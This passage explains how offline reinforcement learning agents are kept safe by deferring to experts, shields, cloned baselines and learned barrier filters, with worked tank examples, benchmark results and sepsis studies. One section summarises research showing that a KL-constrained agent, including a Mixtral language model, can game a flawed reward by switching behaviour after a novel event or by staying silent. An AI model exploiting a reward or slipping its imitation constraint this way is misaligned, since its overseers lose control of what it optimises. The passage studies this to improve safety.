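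Rejection sampling is also a problem because the agent can't undo a completed run. The protein experiment avoids this because the computer can discard a sequence of 32 symbols before anyone tests it. The agent could likewise discard a plan for the heater's next hour before running it, as long as the plan didn't depend on new temperature readings during that hour. Prinster and colleagues don't test a controller that reacts at every step, and their guarantee doesn't cover one whose actions change the mix of states it will face.

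## When the safety expert is unsafe, unavailable or itself learned

Conformal Policy Control works only if the safe policy already meets the risk limit. Every method that defers to an expert relies on some version of this assumption. The assumption can fail when the expert itself takes risks, has to act in conditions it was not built for, or is available only as a copy learned from data.

### Inherited risk

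The tank's expert overshoots in 1% of its visits to the temperature limit. Over 100 independent visits, the chance of at least one overshoot is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. SPIBB copies the expert's use of high heat, so it has the same risk even when it collects more reward than the expert. An agent that deferred in only one visit in ten, and otherwise chose medium heat, would still have a 9.5% chance of an overshoot over 100 visits.

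An expert may also be safe only in the states engineers designed it for. With the same heater power, a half-full tank warms about twice as fast as a full one, so a rule tuned on full tanks may turn the heat down too late. If half-full tanks are rare in the data, a coverage gate will switch to this expert for them.

Control theorists define safety relative to the starting state. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, call a system safe under a given controller if every run that starts inside a set of safe states stays inside it. The definition doesn't cover runs that start outside the set. An expert that always turns the heat down at 70 °C may never overshoot when it controls the whole batch, but may overshoot when an agent hands over at 79 °C with the heater on high.

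### Removing unsafe actions before running SPIBB

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* drops the assumption that the expert is safe. It uses the dataset to build a shield, a list of the actions allowed in each state, and applies the shield to the expert as well as the agent. Engineers must supply three things: the unsafe states, the target states, and the transition graph, which shows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. The method then works as follows:

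1. Estimate the probability of every transition in the graph from the data, and put an interval around it. Transitions missing from the graph get a probability of exactly zero.
2. For each action, compute the lowest probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This assumes the worst transition probabilities that the intervals allow, and the safest available actions afterwards.
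3. Remove every action whose worst-case probability of failure is not below a threshold θ.
4. Divide the expert's probability for the removed actions equally among the remaining ones.
5. Run SPIBB with this shielded expert as the baseline. The removed actions stay at zero, however many records they have.

Each interval extends on either side of the estimate by

√(ln(2 / δ_T) / (2N(s, a)))

where δ_T is the permitted probability of error for the whole model, divided by the number of transitions.

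Suppose the tank's graph shows that only high heat can lead to an overshoot, and the permitted error is 0.1. With two records of high heat, the formula gives 1.05, so the interval covers every probability. In the worst case, high heat is almost certain to cause an overshoot, so the shield removes that action even though both records ended well.

| Policy | Low | Medium | High | True value | Overshoots |
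|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 1% |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 1% |
| Shielded expert | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Shielded SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

This result depends heavily on the graph. If the graph allowed an overshoot after any setting, 40 uneventful uses of low heat would still leave a worst-case risk of 24%. Reducing that to 2% would require about 6,000 uneventful uses. When no action passes, the implementation allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, so the agent can still act but the guarantee no longer applies. A graph that omits a real route to an unsafe state is worse, because the shield then treats that route as impossible.

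The shield guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action has a true failure probability of at most θ if the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. This doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken and the agent need not choose the safest actions later. If every step of a ten-step run carries a 1% risk and the safest continuation carries none, the shield allows each step at a threshold slightly above 1%, but the run fails 9.6% of the time.

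The experiments used four benchmarks:

- Random environments with 50 states, five of them traps.
- Wet Chicken, the boat near a waterfall, with 26 states.
- Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery ice.
- A simplified Pacman, in which the agent crosses a 7 × 7 maze while two ghosts move at random. It has 117,649 states.

The threshold θ was 0.01 for Pacman and 0.2 for the others. The experts were deliberately imperfect. Three mixed a sensible policy equally with random actions, and the one for Wet Chicken was 95% random. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, so the 1%-CVaR is the mean of the worst ten.

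With small datasets, the shield improved both the average and the 1%-CVaR of SPIBB and of DUIPI, which penalises uncertain action values. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed similarly. The largest gain was in Pacman, where the 1%-CVaR with the shield was better than the average without it at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, shielded agents trained on little data avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal.

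These results measure safety only indirectly. In all four tasks, only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a negative score means that a policy sometimes enters them. A policy with a positive score may enter them too, since rewards for success can outweigh the penalties. In the random environments, even the shielded methods began slightly below zero. The comparison also favours the shield, because it uses knowledge of the unsafe states and the graph, and ordinary SPIBB doesn't.

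A fixed threshold can also make the shielded expert worse as data accumulate. This happened in some of the benchmarks because the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed risky actions again. At θ = 0.3, the tank's shield would readmit high heat, which has a true risk of 20%, after about 220 uses.

### Estimating an expert from its records

The expert's action probabilities are often unknown, for example when the expert is a group of doctors or plant operators. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them as N(s, a) / N(s), the share of visits to state s on which the expert took action a. In a state with no visits, they give every action the same probability.

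They prove that any algorithm with a safe policy improvement guarantee keeps one when it uses this estimate, but the permitted loss relative to the true expert grows by

(2R / (1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N))

and the failure probability grows by 2δ′. Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of recorded runs. The proof treats the estimate as a policy that could have produced the data, applies the original guarantee to it, and then adds a limit on how much worse it can be than the true expert.

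N counts runs instead of individual decisions because the decisions within a run depend on one another. No setting of the algorithm can shrink the extra term. Otherwise, an engineer could start with an empty dataset, claim that the best possible policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of matching that policy.

In the 25-square gridworld, with γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, the calculated extra loss with 10,000 runs is about 5, although no policy there can lose more than 1. Reducing the extra loss to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs.

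In random environments with a strong expert, the estimated expert did slightly worse than the true one on small datasets, and much worse in its worst 1% of runs. But SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly higher averages with the estimate than with the expert's true action probabilities. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors in the estimate help more than they hurt, because the agent gains where the estimate overuses a good action and can learn to avoid states where it overuses a bad one.

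On the helicopter task, a neural network cloned the expert from 3,000 or 10,000 recorded steps. The table gives the mean score over 1,000 datasets and the 1% quantile, the score that 99% of runs exceeded.

| Policy | 3,000 steps: mean, 1% quantile | 10,000 steps: mean, 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| True expert | 2.27, 2.18 | 2.27, 2.18 |
| Cloned expert | 1.47, 0.75 | 1.88, 1.34 |
| SPIBB with true expert | 2.85, 1.90 | 3.34, 2.39 |
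| SPIBB with clone | 2.29, 1.43 | 2.97, 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB with true expert | 2.99, 2.31 | 3.54, 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB with clone | 2.48, 1.71 | 3.30, 2.47 |
| Double DQN, no expert | −0.77, −1.00 | 0.25, −1.00 |

A poor clone was far better than no expert. With 10,000 steps, Soft-SPIBB performed only slightly worse when it used the clone. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB using the clone still matched the true expert on average, but its 1% quantile was about a third lower.

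A second clone, based on distance-weighted counts, scored only 1.26 by itself with 10,000 steps. Soft-SPIBB averaged 3.45 with this clone, higher than with the neural clone, but its 1% quantile was lower, at 2.09. A clone's own average score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a fallback.

### A clone is weakest where the agent needs it

SPIBB defers to the expert on state-action pairs with few records, and those records are all the clone has to learn from. In the tank's well-recorded state, the clone's estimate of the probability of high heat is good, at 2/54, or 3.7%, compared with the expert's 5%. But if the expert behaves the same way in a state with only five records, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them uses high heat, and the clone will then choose it at least 20% of the time. In a state with no records, a clone that gives every action equal probability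 chooses high heat a third of the time. If high heat is as risky there as near the limit, the tank overshoots 6.7% of the time.

A neural clone can do better than this if similar states call for similar actions, but it can also extrapolate badly. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) acknowledge in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that even clones trained only on safe records can do so. Their method assumes a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states. This policy can be a hand-made controller or a clone of recorded behaviour. It doesn't need to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn.

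They warn that a cloned policy doesn't strictly guarantee safety in operation, because it can fit the safe records and still have some probability of going outside them. They therefore never let the clone control the system, and use it only to constrain an agent that trains offline on the safe dataset.

The constraint is a KL penalty with imitation weight λ. As before, it multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(Q/λ) and rescales the results. The reference is the behaviour policy mixed with a small share η of random actions. This keeps the KL divergence finite, but it also means the penalty never rules out an action completely. Suppose a tank controller uses low heat 75% of the time, medium 25% and high never. With η = 0.01, the reference gives high heat a probability of 0.33%. If the value network wrongly extrapolates a value of 9 for high heat, and λ = 1, the finished policy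 will use it 11% of the time. Safe records cannot correct this error, because they never show high heat going wrong.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The agents learned well with hand-made controllers, and with a cloned controller when the actions were discrete. With cloned policies and continuous actions, the agents were cautious but performed poorly, and their value estimates became unreliable. The researchers attribute this to imperfect estimates of the behaviour policy.

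### When staying close to the clone is not enough

A KL penalty compares the agent with the clone, so it can be small even when the agent departs far from the expert. Suppose the expert is the controller that never uses high heat, and its clone uses high heat 1% of the time. The clone's divergence from the expert is only 0.01 by the measure that training usually minimises. An agent that also uses high heat 1% of the time has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the expert, because it does something the expert never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can happen however small the two measured divergences are.

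An agent can also amplify the clone's error. If the clone wrongly gives high heat a 1% probability, choosing it with certainty at one visit adds ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 units of divergence, so an agent allowed 10 units for a whole run could do this twice. SPIBB is less exposed because a 1% error on a rare pair stays at 1%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakness is most serious in new situations. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the expert and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. For any such model, there is another that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then maximises the agent's reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. The agent can wait for the event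 and then switch to maximising reward, with a one-off penalty of about 20 × ln 2 = 14 units. After the switch, similar behaviour adds little to the penalty because the imitator now predicts it.

More training data hardly helps. As more events happen, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but the researchers prove that its complexity grows extremely slowly. All of this matters when the reward is flawed, so that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward would be a bad one, as with a tank whose reward measures only speed.

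They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the original model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 units per conversation. It learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little more.

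At a limit of 10 units, the agent can adopt a behaviour throughout even if the original model gives it a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's above the agent's in 85% of cases at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one.

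Lengthening the conversation without raising the total limit did not change how often silence occurred when the limit was 10 units, and made silence more common when it was 20. Average divergence per step is therefore a misleading safety measure, because a long run can contain one switch with high divergence followed by many steps with low divergence.

The evidence is limited because no real system can run the ideal imitator, and because the theory requires a policy that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence was not simple for that reason. The helicopter results also show that a clone can be a useful reference when the reward is sound and the task stays the same. They don't contradict the theorem, which concerns flawed rewards and events that never appear in the data.

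A different distance measure wouldn't solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the estimated reward. This holds even if the reference is the true expert. A KL limit at least gives zero probability to any action the reference never takes.

Cohen and colleagues instead recommend a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the expert gives it. Suppose one plausible model of the tank's expert gives low, medium and high heat probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The pessimistic values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true expert is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives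 an action more probability than the expert does. Requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator is then at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the expert.

The imitator's probability of asking for help approaches zero over time, because the sum of the cubes of these probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for realistic problems. An ensemble of clones might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without strong reason to think it covers all the important possibilities.

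### A learned filter for agent and expert

A separate safety filter can check every command from the agent or the expert. V-OCBF, a method from Tayal and colleagues, learns such a filter from a fixed dataset. Engineers supply a safety margin ℓ(x), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states. For the tank, the margin could be the number of degrees below the limit.

A state with a positive margin can still be doomed, so the method trains a network B(x), called a barrier function, to predict the smallest margin still to come. Its training target is

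(1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min(ℓ(x), B(x′))

where x′ is the next recorded state and γ is close to 1. If the tank is 5 °C below its limit but stored heat will carry it 1 °C above, the barrier should be close to −1, and the filter treats the state as unsafe already.

In operation, the filter takes the proposed command and finds the nearest one for which

(rate of change of B) + κ(B) ≥ 0

The function κ sets how fast B may fall. With κ(B) = 0.5B per minute, B may fall by 2.5 per minute when it is 5, by 0.5 when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. If the barrier and the model of the system were exact, a system that started in the safe set would stay there. A system that starts outside the set has no such guarantee, although the condition pushes it back towards safety.

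The main test used a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle. The dataset contained 1,500 runs with random steering, which the vehicle's controller was trained to imitate. The controller completed 48.9% of runs safely without a filter and 98.3% with one. Earlier learned barriers reached between 92.5% and 93.6%. A filter can therefore make a bad controller much safer, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help a competent expert.

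Some of the remaining failures come from the learned model of the vehicle's motion, which the filter uses to predict how B will change. With the true equations of motion, 99.5% of runs were safe. When the learned model was also used to train the barrier, the share of safe runs fell to 94.6%, because the model had to predict the results of actions outside the data.

The filter is trained on the same records as the agent, so it can share the agent's mistakes. Its training emphasises the better outcomes seen in each state, to reflect what a good controller could achieve. This works well if each action has one fixed result, but it can hide random accidents. Suppose an action gives the tank a barrier value of +5 in 80% of cases and −5 in the other 20%. If training penalises estimates below the target nine times as heavily as estimates above it, the learned value settles at about 4.7, and the filter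 rates the state as safe.

The filter may also find no command that meets the condition. The practical version then permits a violation, with a heavy penalty, so that the system always has a command to carry out. Tayal and colleagues report that this was rarely necessary in their tests, but they caution that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

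## Testing these agents on safety-critical control tasks

V-OCBF's filter made a controller much safer, but that controller had learned from random steering. To judge such a result, we need to know what the test counted, what the researchers compared the system with, and how many runs they did.

### What to measure

Reward and safety violations need separate scores, because a combined score lets extra reward make up for an accident. Averages also hide the worst runs, so a test should report conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean over a fixed percentage of the worst runs, or a similar measure. This takes many runs, since the 5% CVaR of 60 episodes is the mean of only the worst three.

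The test results should also include how often the agent defers to the expert. If the expert makes 99% of the decisions, the results mostly measure the expert's performance.

Testers should report violations in thinly covered states separately. Suppose 2% of decisions fall in such states, and a system causes an accident in 10% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall accident rate is about 0.3%, so an expert with a rate of 0.5% in all states looks worse overall, although it is 20 times safer where data are thin. Testers should also define "thinly covered" by a different measure from the one the gate uses. Otherwise, the count will miss any thinly covered state that the gate wrongly treats as familiar.

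### What to compare the system with

Suppose the tank is near its limit in 100 of every 1,000 decisions and can't overshoot in the others. The agent has learned from its two lucky records to choose high heat near the limit. Because it has only two, a gate that requires ten uses of the chosen action defers to the expert on all 100 of those decisions.

| System | Overshoots per 1,000 decisions | Average result near the limit |
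|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Agent alone | 20 | −4 |
| Agent with the gate | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Agent with random deferral, 10% of decisions | 18.1 | −3.1 |

The gate prevents 95% of the overshoots that occur when the agent acts alone. Random deferral uses the expert just as often but prevents fewer than 10%, so the benefit comes from the gate's timing. Near the limit, however, the system is no better than the expert or a simple clone, so any advantage over them must come from the other 900 decisions.

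Random takeovers should also last as long as the real ones, because an expert can complete a driving manoeuvre in 50 consecutive steps but not in 50 separate ones.

### Making data thin on purpose

Researchers can create thin coverage by deleting records from a large dataset and training on the rest. If they keep a random 10% of the tank's 54 records, about five remain, and there is an 81% chance that both uses of high heat are deleted, leaving no examples of that action. Deleting every record above a certain temperature is a better test of whether the gate detects unfamiliar states, because it removes one range of states and leaves the rest of the data intact.

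Deleting records because of their results is risky. Suppose the data contained 40 uses of high heat, eight of which overshot. If those eight were deleted, the remaining 32 would all show a result of 9, and high heat would look both excellent and well tested.

After testers remove a region from the training data, they can run the agent there in a simulator and observe the results of its actions. With real records, they can only check its choices against the deleted data.

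### No failures in 300 runs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 runs without a failure. The tank's expert overshoots on 1% of its visits to the limit, so it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 visits without an overshoot.

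The rule applies separately to each group of states. If 2% of decisions fall in thinly covered states, it takes about 15,000 decisions to collect 300 in those states.

The runs must also be independent. Many episodes with one trained policy show how that policy behaves, but another training run may produce a different one. Even if all three of three training runs produce a safe policy, the failure rate across training runs could still be as high as 63%.

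### D4RL and DSRL

Researchers tested TD3+BC, GORL and SCAS on D4RL, which measures reward. Its datasets for three simulated running robots come from random, partly trained and expert policies, or from mixtures of these. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so episode length is a rough measure of safety. HalfCheetah lacks even this measure because every episode in its data lasts 1,000 steps.

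*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a benchmark of 38 datasets that follows D4RL's format but adds a cost to every record. Its optional filters change a dataset before training, and testers could use them to make coverage thin. According to *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), 16 of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks require one of two simulated robots to press buttons, push objects, circle, or reach goals while avoiding hazards. The other five Safety-Gymnasium tasks limit the speed of running robots. The remaining datasets cover eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with shorter episodes and nine driving tasks in MetaDrive.

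The standard procedure uses three training runs and three cost limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the limits as 10, 20 and 40 per episode for Bullet and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium.

DSRL can therefore show whether an agent is safe in the sense used for FOCAL, meaning that its average cost is within the limit. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, such an agent may still commit dozens of violations per episode. The benchmark's standard scores also don't measure how often an agent defers or how it behaves in states with little training data.

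### Results on DSRL under a tight limit

In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods on the eight Bullet tasks with a limit of 5. They point out that industrial processes and energy systems need limits this tight, which researchers have seldom studied.

O3SRL applies a multiplier λ to the cost, choosing it from five fixed values between 0 and 5 instead of adjusting it continuously. It trains the policy with TD3+BC. After every ten training steps, it becomes more likely to choose the values of λ under which the current policy scores badly. If the policy's cost is too high, those are the high values, so the next steps penalise cost more heavily.

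The table shows six of the nine methods, averaged over the eight tasks. A cost of 1 is the maximum allowed.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe records only | 1 of 8 | 0.46 | 2.03 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 0.46 | 14.5 |
| CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 5 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
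| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Cloning broke the limit on seven tasks even though every run it copied had stayed within it, as we would expect if small copying errors take the robot into unfamiliar states. Averages over tasks can mislead. CAPS has an average cost just under 1, but its cost on one drone task was 5.7 times the limit.

O3SRL was the only one of the nine to meet the limit on every task, but again only on average. On the same drone task, its mean cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, so one of the three training runs must have had a cost of about twice the limit, as with FOCAL's simulated car. Each run was tested on 20 episodes. Even if all 60 episodes on a task were independent and free of violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

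FISOR exceeded the limit on two tasks here, but Keswani and colleagues found that it stayed within the limit on every task they tested. Such disagreements are not surprising with three training runs per task.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on false rewards that were all set to zero, replaced with random numbers or reversed in sign. Many of the agents trained on false rewards still did well. On some Hopper datasets, they performed better and fell less often than agents trained by behaviour cloning, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

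Li and colleagues attribute this to two factors that work together. Offline algorithms tend to be pessimistic, assigning low values to futures for which they have no data. Many datasets also stop recording when something goes wrong, so the longest runs are the best ones. In Hopper, an agent that only tries to stay within the data will keep the robot upright.

The tank example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent sees only zero rewards and subtracts 1/√N from the value of each action as a penalty for thin data. Low heat then scores −0.16, medium −0.29 and high −0.71, so the agent always chooses low heat. Low heat has a true value of 5, better than the expert's 4.8, and never overshoots. With the true rewards and the same penalty, the agent would choose high heat, because its score of 9 − 0.71 is still the highest. The agent trained on zero rewards would therefore do better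 than both the expert and the agent trained on the true rewards, despite learning nothing about the task.

The effect depends on the data. On HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length, agents trained on false rewards mostly did no better than behaviour cloning. They also did worse than agents trained on true rewards when the dataset mixed many different policies, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor.

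On Safety-Gymnasium, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a cost and then ran two ordinary offline algorithms without a cost limit. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method on each task, although the agents still had high costs on the circle tasks. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. When accidents happen at random, as in the tank, deleting them also carries the risk described above.

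These findings make it harder to credit a safety improvement to the expert. An imitation term keeps the agent close to familiar behaviour, and on a dataset like Hopper's this alone may prevent falls. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on false rewards as well as true ones, and they propose a measure of how much the data help:

best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with false rewards)

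If the best possible score is 100, the measure is 4 when the worst agent trained with false rewards scores 75, and 1 when it scores 0. A measure of 1 means the data give no advantage without correct rewards.

Another useful test is to replace the safety expert with a clone of the recorded behaviour while keeping the imitation weight the same. If the accident rate doesn't change, the expert's knowledge contributed nothing. Verma and colleagues' comparison with TD3+BC partly controls for the effect of imitation, because TD3+BC also stays close to the data.

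### Why records can't score new actions

Hospital records show only the results of treatments that clinicians actually gave. This limits off-policy evaluation, including the importance weighting described earlier.

To score a policy that always uses medium heat, we give each of the 12 medium records a weight of 54/12 = 4.5 and ignore the others. The estimate is 6, which is correct. For a policy that always uses high heat, each of the two high records gets a weight of 27, and the estimate is 9, but the correct value is −4. If the operators had never used high heat, every record would have a weight of zero, and the simple estimate would be 0 however good or bad high heat is.

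In a sequence of decisions, the weights from each step are multiplied together. If clinicians choose the agent's preferred treatment a quarter of the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in a million receives the whole course the agent would have given. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) warns that a few episodes can therefore determine the whole estimate. Doubly robust methods, which combine the weights with a learned model, reduce this problem but can still be unreliable when data are limited.

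The alternative to importance weighting is to learn a model of the environment and simulate the new policy in it. On small datasets from a simple simulated task, Sonabend-W and colleagues found that their model-based estimates were much more accurate than those from importance weighting. But a model's predictions for actions missing from the data are guesses. Its predictions can also be biased by how the actions in the data were chosen. For example, doctors give many drugs only to very ill patients, so a naive model may predict that the drugs do harm.

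These estimates are most reliable for a policy that nearly always defers to the expert, because its decisions match the records. New actions might make the agent better or more dangerous than the expert, but the estimates are least reliable for those actions.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and clinicians treating it must repeatedly decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Two studies used records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, and reached very different conclusions.

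Sonabend-W and colleagues used 12,991 episodes, each with ten decisions four hours apart. They grouped patients' conditions into 1,000 states and doses into 25 actions. They based the reward on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.

The ESRL method samples many models of the environment that are consistent with the data. In each state, it counts the models in which the agent's best action has a higher value than the one clinicians usually choose. If the share of models in which it doesn't is below a threshold α, the agent takes its own action. Otherwise, it follows the clinicians. For example, if the agent's action is no better in 5 of 250 models (2%), the agent would take it with α = 0.05 but defer to the clinicians with α = 0.01. When a treatment is rare in the data, its estimated value varies widely across the models, so the agent usually defers.

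On the sepsis data, ESRL hardly ever departed from the clinicians' decisions, and Sonabend-W and colleagues concluded that the data did not support any improvement on them. Methods without this test, including ordinary Q-learning, were estimated to do worse than the clinicians. The small amount of data per state-action pair helps explain why ESRL departed so rarely. There were about 104,000 training decisions for 25,000 pairs, an average of four per pair, and many pairs must have had none.

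*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 18,923 stays from the same database. Its method, OGSRL, treats states and doses as continuous. A "guardian" measures the density of the data around each combination of state and treatment, and training limits how often the agent enters low-density regions. Two further limits keep blood oxygen at 92% or above and urine output at 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour or above. The guardian works only in training, so no clinician takes over during a run.

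| Policy | Estimated mortality | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.32% | not applicable |
| CQL | 4.86% | 79% |
| CQL with guardian | 5.53% | 91% |
| OGSRL without the two medical limits | 2.32% | 57% |
| OGSRL | 1.38% | 55% |

The abstract describes this as a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, but the agent treated no patients. It trained in a model that predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases, and Yan and colleagues estimated mortality by running the finished policy in the same kind of model. If the model overestimates a treatment's benefit, the agent will learn to use that treatment and will score well for it in the evaluation. For example, a model of this kind built from the tank's 54 records would predict that constant high heat never overshoots.

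The low agreement makes this a serious concern. If the policy matches the clinicians on 55% of decisions and each match is independent, it would match them at all ten steps of a course of treatment for about one patient in 400. The other estimates depend on predictions about treatment sequences that few real patients received.

The evidence for the guardian is stronger. Without it, the agent trained in the model almost never agreed with the clinicians, and its simulated patients became too unrealistic to estimate mortality. The guardian prevented this, though it slightly raised the mortality estimate for CQL. Compared with the clinicians, OGSRL also reduced the share of simulated states with low oxygen by 50% and the share with low urine output by 20%.

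Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from a single hospital system, that treatment can change faster than every four hours, and that the agent doesn't control antibiotics or ventilation, which are also part of sepsis care. They present OGSRL as a tool to support clinicians' decisions.

### Crossing a city in real time

Most simulators pause while the agent chooses an action. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated city that keeps running while the agent decides. The agent follows one of 36 routes along pavements and crossings, among pedestrians, vehicles and hazards such as spilled oil.

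The first tests covered eight vision-language models, which take in images and text and had no training on the task. In the hardest setting, the models reached the destination in 91.3% of runs when the simulator paused while they decided what to do, and in 94.1% when it kept running. But without the pauses, the share of runs with no collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, mostly because pedestrians and other moving objects hit the agent while it was still deciding. When the models spent more time reasoning, collisions rose to 62.0 per run.

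An expert that takes over also needs time to decide what to do. A test that pauses the environment during a handover would miss the kind of crash described earlier, in which the expert brakes correctly but too late.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model by offline reinforcement learning. Their expert, a hand-written route planner, supplied 105 training runs. It could read the exact positions and speeds of pedestrians from the simulator, while the agent saw only camera images and text. A second agent trained on the expert's runs plus 120 runs by the first agent. The researchers tested every policy twice on each of 16 tasks in two unfamiliar maps, with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision.

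| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Cloning, most likely action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| Cloning, random draw | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Offline RL, expert data | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Offline RL, expert and own data | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

The final agent had less than a third as many collisions as the better clone. But collisions with vehicles, which the benchmark treats as unrecoverable, were equally common for both agents, at about four in 32 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 4% and 29%.

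The comparison also depends heavily on how the clone chooses its actions. Both clones use the same network, which rated waiting slightly above moving at some crossings, so the one that always took its most likely action sometimes waited forever. The offline agent would have looked far better if it had been compared only with that clone.

The main comparison leaves out the expert, so it doesn't show how much performance the agent lost by having only camera images and text. The expert also never took control during the tests, so they show that its data can train a safer agent but don't test deferral to it.

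### A test plan for an industrial plant

A plant can test an agent using simulation, past records and real operation together, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. Suppose engineers want to test an agent on the tank, which comes near its limit ten times a day.

A simulator can produce thousands of visits in an hour, but it has to model the risk of high heat accurately. If the probability of overshoot is p, high heat is worth 9 − 65p, which beats medium heat whenever p is below about 4.6%. If the simulator put the risk at 4% instead of 20%, the most dangerous setting would appear best, and more simulated runs would not reveal the error.

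Past records come from the real tank, but they contain only the two lucky uses of high heat. The engineers can collect more data by running the agent in shadow mode, where it proposes an action at every step but the expert stays in control. In 30 days the tank reaches its limit 300 times, and the expert uses high heat in about 15 of those cases. Each use has a 20% chance of overshooting, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. A month in shadow mode would therefore probably expose the mistake, and it would add no risk because the expert would have taken the same actions anyway. The engineers would also learn how often the gate would defer, but not where the agent's own actions would have led.

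Only real operation with the agent in control can show that. Here the trial should begin with the gate in place and medium heat as the only new choice. If 300 visits pass without an overshoot, the engineers can conclude that the agent's overshoot rate is probably no higher than the expert's 1%. However, a policy that exactly matched the expert's rate would have a 95% chance of overshooting at least once in 300 visits and failing the test.

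Comparing the two overshoot rates directly would be fairer but much slower. If the agent overshoots in 2% of visits and the expert in 1%, the engineers would need about 2,300 visits under each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten visits a day, the test would take about 15 months, and the agent would overshoot about 46 times.
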